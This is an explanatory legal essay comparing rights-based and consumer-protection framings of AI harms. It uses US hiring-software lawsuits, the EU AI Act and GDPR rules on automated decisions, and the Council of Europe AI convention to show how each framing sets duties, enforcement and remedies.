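# How framing AI harms as rights violations or consumer issues changes legal obligations

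## Two legal framings and six questions to ask of any duty

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, lawmakers and courts can treat the harm as a rights violation, a consumer issue or both. A rights-based framing treats it as interference with a fundamental or human right, such as the right to equal treatment, whether or not the injured person bought or used anything. A consumer framing treats it as deceptive or unfair conduct in trade, or as a wrong done to a buyer or user. The choice affects who owes a duty, when the duty begins, who can enforce it and what penalties or remedies follow a breach. Lawyers often associate the rights framing with the European Union and the consumer framing with the United States, which is accurate as a general tendency. Bowen and Lölfing, in *Patchwork vs Framework*, describe US regulation of AI as centred on the consumer and the marketplace,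 and EU regulation as centred on a wider set of interests that includes safety, fundamental rights and democratic values. Both framings exist in both places, and Americans, for example, have used both in complaints about software that screens job applicants.

### One kind of rejection, three legal claims

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from the vendor Workday. Every application was rejected, often within minutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts how he then sued Workday, but none of the employers, under federal employment discrimination statutes. Those statutes mainly bind employers, and Workday was not hiring. But one of them, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that a vendor could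 be such an agent if employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which concern practices that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others. Workday denies the allegations. According to a company statement in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), its tools look only at job qualifications and make no hiring decisions. In her rulings up to June 2026, Judge Lin has decided which claims may go ahead but has not found that the software discriminates.

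Under this framing, the vendor must avoid disadvantaging a protected group. The disparate-impact rule does not require anyone to tell Mobley that software scored him, show him the score or correct a mistake in it. He would also have no claim under it if the software rejected good candidates at random, evenly across all groups.

A rejection can also result from a hiring test that its seller misdescribed. In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to investigate Aon, which sells online hiring tests. The ACLU had already filed discrimination charges over two of those tests on behalf of a biracial, autistic applicant, so it was treating one person's experience as both a rights violation and a consumer issue. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction,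 and Other Relief* (2024) quotes the phrase "bias-free" from Aon's advertising for the tests and "no possibility of bias" from a guide for candidates. The ACLU alleged that the personality test measures traits that closely track autism, depression and anxiety.

The deception charge adds a duty to describe the product truthfully, and it protects different people. According to JD Supra's *AI Hiring Tools Under Attack*, the misled consumers are the employers who buy the tests. Aon could in principle answer much of this charge by correcting its advertising and still sell the same test. Perhaps for that reason, the ACLU added a charge of unfairness, which covers injury to workers as well as employers and challenges the sale of the tests themselves.

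A third group of lawyers went to a statute from 1970. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* concerns Eightfold AI, a company whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success in a job. The plaintiffs, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, argue that such a score is a "consumer report", like the file that a background-check company sells. If they are right, several duties appear at once:

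- The employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get the applicant's permission.
- The employer must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.
- The company that compiles the report must follow reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible, and must investigate errors that the applicant disputes.

The case does not depend on whether the score is biased. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes the theory as sidestepping discrimination law entirely. An undisclosed score would violate the statute even if it were unbiased, and a biased score could satisfy the disclosure rules. Eightfold replies that the Act does not apply. It says it is a software company that neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support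 of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The judge heard argument on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote.

### What a fundamental right is, and whom it binds

A fundamental right protects an interest, such as privacy or free expression, that a constitution, charter or treaty puts above ordinary legislation. A government may usually limit the right only for reasons that a court can examine. People hold these rights without buying anything or signing a contract. The usual term is "human right" in international treaties and "fundamental right" in EU law.

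These texts traditionally bind states much more than companies. Their drafters were thinking of governments, which can imprison, censor and confiscate. Only states and bodies made up of states join the treaties, so a person who goes to the European Court of Human Rights brings a case against a state, never against a software vendor. The focus on states also rests on principle, because companies have rights of their own, which someone has to weigh against the rights of the people they affect. Most legal systems leave much of that weighing to the legislature. Elon Musk's company xAI invoked its own rights when it challenged Colorado's AI statute in April 2026. According to Epstein Becker Green, it argued that a duty to avoid unequal treatment or impact compelled speech and so violated the First Amendment.

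A right therefore needs a further step before it binds a company. A legislature can turn the right into a duty on private parties by statute, as the US Congress did with Title VII. A state may have a positive obligation, which is a duty under human rights law to protect people from others, including companies. Some courts also apply certain rights directly between private parties. If a drafter writes only that AI must respect fundamental rights, without naming who must do what, the clause may not bind any company.

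### What consumer law protects, and why

Consumer law starts from the sale. The seller knows more about the product than the buyer does and usually writes the contract, and one buyer's loss is often too small to justify a lawsuit. Legislatures respond by forbidding misleading claims and unfair terms, holding producers liable for defective goods, and letting a public authority act where individual buyers would not. These rules bind companies directly, a large practical advantage over a right that needs a statute before it can bind them.

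The weak point of the consumer framing is its link to trade, because the person harmed may not be the buyer. Employers, not Mobley, bought Workday's software and used it on him. Legislatures can close this gap by defining "consumer" more broadly. The Fair Credit Reporting Act treats the person a report describes as a consumer, even if that person is only looking for work, and Colorado's 2024 AI statute used "consumers" for a group that included employees. The definition of "consumer" is therefore often the first thing to check in a consumer statute, and sometimes it decides the matter.

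No jurisdiction uses only one framing. The EU has strong consumer law, with directives on unfair commercial practices, unfair contract terms and defective products, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights contains an article on consumer protection. Herbosch calls the EU's AI Act "value-driven" in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, but Bowen and Lölfing describe it as based on the EU's usual method for making goods safe, with fundamental rights added. In the US, civil rights statutes apply to private employers, and since January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has expressly covered discrimination through AI in hiring and firing.

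Some comparisons make the contrast look sharper than it is. Nizza (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, used language-processing software to compare the vocabulary of the two systems and found that the European texts emphasized protecting rights, while the American texts emphasized innovation and leadership. However, the American texts were four executive orders from 2025. They did not include Title VII or any consumer statute, so the result describes one administration's policy better than it describes US law.

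### Duties before harm and liability after it

A preventive duty requires a company to assess, test, document or report before any harm occurs. Liability arises afterwards, when someone shows a breach and, usually, a resulting injury. The AI Act lists job screening as a high-risk use and requires the provider, the body that develops and supplies the system, to complete an assessment before selling it. From December 2, 2027, when those duties begin to apply, a provider can be in breach even if its system has not rejected anyone. By contrast, Mobley had no case against Workday until its customers had turned him down.

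A drafter can frame a duty as a right or as consumer protection and, with either framing, make it apply before or after the harm. Title VII protects a right, yet in Mobley's case it operated after the rejection. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is consumer law, and its central duties apply before the employer has seen the report. Bowen and Lölfing come close to matching rights with prevention and consumer law with liability when they call the EU's risk tiers gates on market access and the American ones triggers for later enforcement, but these hiring cases do not fit that pattern.

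The best argument for acting early is that injured people often cannot find out what happened to them. More than 80 percent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys that Claims Journal cites, yet few applicants have sued. Experts suggest that many never learn that software was involved. Herbosch adds that machine-learning systems rely on statistical correlations, which often make their output effectively inexplicable, even to their developers. A claimant who must prove why a system rejected them will find that difficult.

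Prevention has drawbacks too. It burdens developers whose systems would never have hurt anyone, and it can become mere paperwork; Bowen and Lölfing warn of "compliance theatre". Colorado's legislature repealed a duty of care and annual impact assessments before they took effect and replaced them with narrower notice duties. Herbosch would keep a few cheap procedural rules, mainly on documentation, and tie them to existing liability and discrimination law. The Workday litigation partly supports that proposal. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that the plaintiffs could obtain the underlying data on how the tools performed, but that lawyer-client privilege might protect certain bias-testing data that Workday had prepared at its lawyers' direction. A statute requiring vendors to test for bias and file the results would probably make such data harder to withhold.

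### The six questions

The differences between the three hiring claims come down to six questions, which one can put to any duty in any legal system.

| Question | Discrimination (Mobley) | Misdescribed service (Aon) | Consumer report (Kistler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the duty protect? | Applicants, against disadvantage by race, age, disability and other protected traits | Employers who buy the test; workers too, under the unfairness charge | Any applicant whom a report describes |
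| Who owes it? | The employer, and a vendor that acts as its agent | The vendor | The company that compiles the report, and the employer that uses it |
| When does it begin? | When someone selects or rejects applicants | When the vendor advertises or sells | Before the employer obtains the report |
| What counts as a breach? | An unjustified practice that falls harder on a protected group | A misleading claim, or substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Missing disclosure, permission, copy or means of correction |
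| Who can enforce it? | The applicant, and a federal agency | The FTC | The applicant, and federal agencies |
| What follows from a breach? | An order to change the practice, and back pay | An order to stop | For wilful breaches, actual loss or $100 to $1,000 per violation, plus possible punitive damages |

The question of who can enforce a duty can matter more than the duty's wording. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but Mobley's case continued because the statutes let him sue on his own behalf. By contrast, if the FTC declines to act on the Aon complaint, the ACLU cannot take the claim to court under the same statute. Agencies can also withdraw guidance without any change in the law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2024 that algorithmic hiring scores fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, then withdrew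 the statement in 2025, although the Act had not changed.

The size of a penalty also depends on how violations are counted. The AI Act sets fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for forbidden practices. Texas's AI statute, according to Bowen and Lölfing, allows $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, but first gives a company 60 days to correct a curable breach. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's minimum is only $100 per wilful violation, but if a court counted one violation for each of a million applicants, the minimum would total $100 million.

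### Individual, diffuse and catastrophic harm

The answers also depend on the kind of harm. Mobley alleges individual harm, meaning that an identifiable person lost identifiable jobs. Both framings were designed for cases like this, though they give that person different things.

Diffuse harm spreads over many people or over society, often in amounts too small or too hard to trace for one person to sue. Suppose hundreds of employers use the same tool, and it slightly marks down anyone with a gap in their employment history. Most of those applicants would have been turned down for any particular job anyway, and hardly any could prove that the gap made the difference, but across a labour market many people with past illnesses would work and earn less. There is no sharp line here between individual and diffuse harm. One of the claims that Judge Lin allowed to proceed in June 2026 alleges that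 Workday's software treats such gaps as a stand-in for disability. A year earlier, she had allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, and Workday disclosed in that case that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that causes mass death or very large damage, such as an AI model helping someone to make and release a deadly pathogen. Compensation would do little after such an event, since many of the victims would be dead and the company could not pay for the damage. To be of much use, duties have to apply before the harm occurs. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office every quarter, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Bowen and Lölfing place it among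 statutes centred on the consumer and the marketplace. That seems a stretch, because most of the people such a report could protect need not be the developer's customers.

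## From a fundamental right to a company's duty: the European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees equal treatment, protection of personal data and an effective remedy before a court. It mainly binds EU institutions and member states, and it doesn't specify what a company that sells hiring software must test or document. Two EU regulations turn these rights into duties for companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost everyone who processes personal data and lets the people whose data is processed bring their own claims. The AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on providers of AI systems and fewer on deployers, the bodies that use them. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties that would matter most to a job applicant like Derek Mobley.

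### Five steps from the Charter to the vendor

The Charter protects the right not to suffer discrimination but gives the EU no new power to legislate, so the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, therefore describe the core of the Act as product safety law. Such law treats a right as something a product can damage, alongside health and safety, and requires the company to keep the damage to an acceptable level.

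Which companies owe that duty depends on the system's risk class. The Act bans a few uses and classes a longer list as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. A CV-screening tool is on the list whether or not it has treated anyone unfairly. A provider may claim an exemption by arguing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document that judgment and register the system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to abolish the registration, but Parliament and Council refused, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces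 new rules*. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so software that scores applicants almost certainly stays in the high-risk class.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. To test whether its tool disadvantages disabled applicants, a vendor needs to know which applicants are disabled, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widened an existing permission to use the data for such testing where strictly necessary. The permission now also covers deployers, and providers of systems outside the high-risk class, though the new provision does not oblige them to look for bias.

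None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold. The Act does not state, for example, how far the acceptance rate of disabled applicants may fall below everyone else's before a provider has to act. It leaves detail to technical standards, which a joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is preparing. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its system is presumed to comply. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer standards inside, and they see a threat to both its substance and its legitimacy. In hiring, whoever writes the standard will largely decide what equal treatment requires of a screening tool, and rejected applicants are unlikely to take part in writing it.

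The next step is a conformity check to verify that the system meets the requirements. For the uses in Annex III, an outside body has a role only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. The vendor of a hiring tool checks its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles.

Finally, each member state must have a market surveillance authority, which can demand a provider's documentation and order it to correct or withdraw a system. Under Article 82, the authority can do so even when a high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers fundamental rights. Bodies that enforce equality or data protection law can also obtain the documentation. Since the Omnibus, their requests under the AI Act go through the market surveillance authority, but they keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

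The Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a large AI company sells a hiring tool built on its own model, a complaint about the tool should go to the AI Office. If a smaller vendor builds a similar tool on that model, the national authority is responsible. The national authority also supervises employers that merely use either tool.

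### The fundamental rights impact assessment

One of the deployers' duties has the rights framing in its name. Article 27, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-risk AI Systems*, applies to public bodies, and to private companies that provide public services, when they deploy an Annex III system for anything except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer, public or private, that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the deployer must set out:

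- the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
- how long and how often it intends to use it
- the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people, given what the provider has disclosed
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements

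The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the AI Office must produce. The deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, or one the provider has made. It must update the information when circumstances change. Article 27 does not require the deployer to send the assessment to the people affected.

A city that uses software to screen applicants for bus-driving jobs would have to carry out this assessment. A supermarket chain that screens applicants with the same software would not, because an ordinary private employer is neither a public body nor a provider of public services. Article 27 therefore leaves out most private employers that use algorithms in hiring.

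The supermarket would probably still owe a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which is in one respect stronger than the assessment Article 27 requires. Gauci compares the two in *The European Union's AI Settlement*. If a data protection assessment shows that a high risk remains after every precaution, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts. Article 27 has no such requirement. A deployer could identify a serious risk of discrimination, describe it on the template, notify the authority and begin using the system the same day without breaching Article 27, though it might breach equality law. The Omnibus lets a deployer copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into its Article 27 assessment, but it did not add a duty to consult before use.

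National legislatures could add stronger protection. The article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum, so authorities in a member state may scrutinise systems more rigorously before deploying them. Member states cannot make the duties on providers stricter, because the EU fully harmonised them so that a system lawful in one member state can be sold in all. On that reading, a member state that wants stronger protection has to require it of the users of AI, starting with its own public bodies.

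### What the person affected can demand

Most of these duties are between companies and authorities. The oldest provision that individuals can invoke themselves is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person request human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

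Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a credit agency can argue that it only calculates a score and the lender decides, while the lender can argue that a human employee made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected much of this reasoning in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency whose score had preceded the refusal of a loan. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency, which knows how the score was produced, would owe the person nothing under Article 22, and the lender would often be unable to explain the score. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the duty to comply therefore falls on the agency rather than on the lender alone. The Court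 also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains applies without anyone having to invoke it. A company without a valid exception is therefore in breach even if no one complains.

SCHUFA left open how much a person may learn about their score, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The CJEU addressed this in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation did not have to include the algorithm, and a mathematical formula would not have been enough. The Court suggested that it might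 be sufficient to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, adds a second right to explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, again excluding critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

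The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so it does not apply where the GDPR's explanation is available. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore expects its practical effect to be limited. Article 86 does, however, extend the right to decisions in which a human has a real part. A recruiter who reads every CV and treats the software's score as one consideration among several is probably not making an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even after SCHUFA, but Article 86 would still cover the recruiter's employer. Many employers describe their hiring this way, so Article 86 may have more effect than AlgoSoc expects.

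Under Article 85 of the Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if the infringement did not harm them (Mishcon de Reya, *Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*). A group like the ACLU would qualify. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 sets no deadline for an answer. (If a national authority refers a suspected breach to the AI Office, the Office must tell it within four months whether it will act.) Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person who is dissatisfied with the data protection authority's response can sue that authority in a national court. Kaminski and Selbst conclude that the AI Act contains no individual right of redress, though national courts might allow people to rely on some of its provisions directly.

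BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) tries to connect these provisions. BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, wants the Commission to issue guidelines for a two-step process in which a person first obtains an explanation and then uses it to complain. The explanation would therefore need enough detail to reveal a breach, such as missing human oversight. BEUC argues that the CJEU's reasoning in Dun & Bradstreet Austria applies to Article 86 because that article also requires a "meaningful" explanation. The argument is plausible, but BEUC is an interested party and the Court has yet to rule on the question. BEUC also calls the right to explanation a "fundamental consumer protection tool", and its campaign for Article 86 shows that European consumer groups use rights law when it serves their aims.

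### What the Omnibus postponed

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus entered into force on July 27 and postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The delay covers the risk classification, the requirements for providers and the duties of deployers, including Article 27. The stated reasons are that the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Member states were required to name their market surveillance authorities by August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

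A vendor that lawfully supplies even one unit of a given type and model before the new date can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. How long will depend on what counts as a significant change, since vendors update software constantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. This deadline is part of the rule on existing systems, so a new system sold to a city in 2028 would probably have to comply immediately, although Cooley presents the date as a general deadline for the public sector.

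The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date remained August 2, 2026. Articles 85 and 86 are outside the postponed sections, so they already apply under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Before the Omnibus, Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) to expect the right to explanation from August 2, 2026.

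It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. It concerns a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but the provision that makes a listed system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant could argue that the reference to the list is enough, and that the legislature would have included Article 86 among the postponed provisions if it had wanted to delay it. The employer has the better textual argument. For a high-risk system that predates the new date, the Act binds operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Every hiring tool in use today is such a system. A careful lawyer would request an explanation under the GDPR and cite Article 86 only in the alternative.

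Several protections apply in the meantime. Since February 2025, the Act has banned certain practices, including inferring people's emotions in the workplace, a ban the Commission's guidelines extend to job interviews. A ban on "nudification" apps followed this month. Providers of new chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. The GDPR and national equality law apply in full, but the Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate bill in November 2025, so anyone relying on SCHUFA should check the article's current wording.

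### A rejected applicant in Vienna

Suppose a woman in Vienna applies for a job at a private retail chain that scores candidates with a vendor's software, and she is rejected within minutes, as Mobley often was. She can first ask the employer for a copy of her personal data. The GDPR entitles her to this copy, normally within a month, and it should include any score linked to her name. She can also ask whether the decision was automated. The speed of the rejection suggests that it was, because a recruiter would have needed longer to weigh her application.

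If the software decided, or a recruiter simply followed its ranking, the employer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. It also owes the applicant an explanation that meets the Dun & Bradstreet standard and, under the contract and consent exceptions, a human review. The explanation could matter more than the review, because if it shows that she lost most of her points for an employment gap caused by illness, she has some basis for a disability claim like the one against Workday.

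The vendor's position is less clear. SCHUFA ran its own database and decided how to use it, which made it a "controller", the party that bears most GDPR duties. A hiring vendor will usually argue that it is a "processor", which handles applicants' data only on the employer's instructions. If so, the applicant's claims are against the employer. A vendor that adds data from elsewhere to applications, or uses them for its own purposes, would look more like SCHUFA. The American cases against Workday and Eightfold involve a similar dispute over whether the vendor is more than a supplier of tools.

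| What she can demand | From whom | Legal basis | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her personal data, including a score | Employer, or vendor if it is a controller | GDPR, Article 15 | Yes |
| An explanation of an automated decision | Employer, or vendor if it is a controller | GDPR, Article 15 | Yes, if the software was decisive |
| Human review and a chance to contest | Employer, or vendor if it is a controller | GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the software was decisive and the decision rested on contract or consent |
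| Notice that the employer used a high-risk system | Employer | AI Act, Article 26 | No, from December 2, 2027 |
| An explanation of the AI's role in a human decision | Employer | AI Act, Article 86 | Doubtful |
| Action against the system itself | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | AI Act, Article 85 | She can complain, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply |

The AI Office has opened a tool for complaints about systems under its sole supervision, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. She could use it only if the vendor, or its corporate group, also developed the underlying model.

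At present, nearly everything she can enforce comes from the GDPR and equality law. The missing notice is a serious gap for applicants who never learn that software scored them. The GDPR requires a controller to disclose automated decisions without being asked, but an employer who believes its recruiters make the decisions will not think this requirement applies.

### Rights protection or risk management?

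Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue against the usual description of EU law as rights-driven, which they attribute above all to the legal scholar Anu Bradford. In their account, the EU's real concern is stability among many states with a long history of conflict, and rights serve as "rhetorical cover" for managing risk. They argue that a country that cares about rights should not assume it ought to copy the EU, because the case for doing so needs evidence like any other. They do not claim that the American approach is better.

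Much of the AI Act's design supports them. Gauci, a Maltese lawyer who builds on their article, points out that a provider may accept a residual risk it judges tolerable, and that no tribunal can halt a deployment on rights grounds alone. He finds the Act closer to anti-money-laundering law, where a bank writes its own risk assessment and supervisors inspect the file, than to environmental law, where the assessment comes before permission and the public takes part. He advises companies to build an "evidence machine". The Omnibus has since provided a better example for their view than either article had. The EU postponed the high-risk duties by sixteen months, largely because a technical committee was running late, and it is hard to imagine a parliament suspending a ban on discrimination for that reason.

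Kaminski and Selbst make a narrower criticism, which is more useful to someone drafting a duty. They question the choice to treat AI systems as products instead of bureaucratic processes. Two employers could use identical software that scores applicants from 0 to 5. If one automatically rejects everyone below 4, while the other has recruiters read every application before consulting the score, their applicants face very different risks. Inspecting the vendor's files would miss most of the difference, because it lies in how each employer organises its hiring. Article 27 does cover the deployer's own process, but ordinary private employers are exempt from it.

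A defender of the EU's description can correctly reply that a law may tolerate some risk and still protect rights, since courts balance rights too. But this reply is incomplete, because a court weighs the interference with a particular person's right, whereas a risk manager can accept a small error rate without considering the people affected by the errors.

A stronger answer is that rights language changes outcomes in court. EU judges interpret a provision in light of its declared purpose, as Kaminski and Selbst themselves stress. In SCHUFA, the Court could have read "decision" more narrowly but declined because that would have left people unprotected. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it relied on a person's need to challenge a decision when it settled how much a company must explain. If the rights language were only rhetoric, the credit agencies should have won at least one of these arguments.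 Mei and Sag apply their thesis to both the GDPR and the AI Act, but it is much less convincing for the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

The product rules can also be defended on practical grounds, because the paperwork they require, which Gauci regards as administrative, could supply the proof that a discrimination claim lacks. Under the AI Act, a provider will have to keep technical documentation whether or not anyone sues, and an equality body will be able to obtain it without the kind of litigation that Mobley's lawyers needed. The benefit depends on equality bodies having the staff to request the documentation and on providers writing it candidly, and nobody will be able to judge either until the duties apply.

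Mei and Sag have the stronger argument about how the AI Act works. The Court tends to read laws in favour of the people they protect, but this helps only when a case reaches it. The SCHUFA case did so because the GDPR allowed a dissatisfied complainant to take a data protection authority to court. Article 85 of the AI Act provides no such route. A legislature that wants to copy the Act and let individuals enforce it would need to require the authority to decide each complaint, and give complainants a right to sue if it does not.

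## From a human right to a state's duty: the Council of Europe convention

The AI Act places duties directly on companies, whereas the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence leaves each state that joins it to decide what to require of companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it is not yet in force and has no court of its own. The same 46 states already have a stronger duty under the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which obliges them to protect people's lives, sometimes against private companies. People can enforce this duty before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

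### What the Framework Convention requires of a state

The Council of Europe (2024) treaty addresses its obligations to "each Party", and most of them require the party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state can comply through laws it already has. The Explanatory Report, a non-binding guide to the text (Council of Europe, 2024), adds that the treaty aims to make states apply their existing human rights obligations to AI, not to create new human rights. States may do so partly through guidance and other measures without legal force.

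Suppose Norway has ratified the treaty, and a Norwegian city uses software to screen applicants for bus-driving jobs. Norway would have to put the treaty's principles into effect through its own law or practice. The principles cover human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. The drafters kept them general on purpose. The equality principle, for example, requires measures to ensure that AI complies with the existing prohibition of discrimination, but it contains no test for whether the city's software discriminates.

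The articles on remedies are more specific. If a system could significantly affect human rights, Norway must ensure that someone documents the relevant information and gives it to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. It must also ensure that a rejected applicant gets enough information to contest a decision "made or substantially informed" by the system, and can complain to a competent authority. This wording covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR. However, each party decides what "significantly" and "substantially" mean, so an applicant in another country might get much less protection.

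Norway must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, according to how severe and probable the harm is. These measures include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. If Norway considers a use incompatible with human rights, it must assess whether to ban or suspend that use, but the decision remains its own. It must also give one or more independent bodies the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance.

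### The choice about private companies

A party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, so a vendor that runs the city's screening under contract is covered. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires the party to "address risks and impacts" and to declare how it will do so. The party can choose between "applying the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to private actors and "taking other appropriate measures".

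The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three declarations. The EU will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act. Norway will also apply them to companies but does not name a law. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" but does not specify any.

Anyone can check the EU's promise against a published statute, although the statute's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Ukraine's promise is much harder to check. The Explanatory Report accepts voluntary measures, so a retailer in Kyiv that screens applicants with software might face only a code of conduct. Ukraine would still have to address the risks, since the report says that merely acknowledging them is not enough. The other 18 signatories can wait until they ratify before choosing an approach, and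 any party can change its declaration later.

The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) objects that the unclear coverage makes the law less predictable, which is especially serious because private companies develop and deploy so much AI. Both criticisms are fair. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. Eleven non-European states, including the United States and Japan, took part, and letting states choose how to cover companies probably made it easier for some of them to sign.

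### Exclusions and enforcement

A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, even if a company carries them out. The exemption covers an activity only as far as it relates to national security, ordinary police work usually stays within the treaty, and the state must still obey other human rights law, so Opinio Juris's term "blanket exemption" is slightly too strong. But the treaty's duties to document, assess and oversee do not apply to exempt activities, and without them outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the state is obeying other human rights law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether.

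The treaty also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. This matters for catastrophic risk because a dangerous model could cause harm before its release, for example if someone stole it. The wording allows a government to argue that testing such a model may interfere with the right to life and therefore falls within the treaty, but a government that preferred not to regulate its laboratories could read the same wording more narrowly.

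The treaty provides no fines, and an individual can't take a complaint under it to an international body. If two parties disagree about its meaning, they must negotiate or find another peaceful solution. Each party must report within two years on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and companies. The parties will also meet in a conference that can make recommendations, which the Explanatory Report describes as not legally binding. Most of the enforcement therefore falls to the oversight bodies that each state sets up.

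### Status

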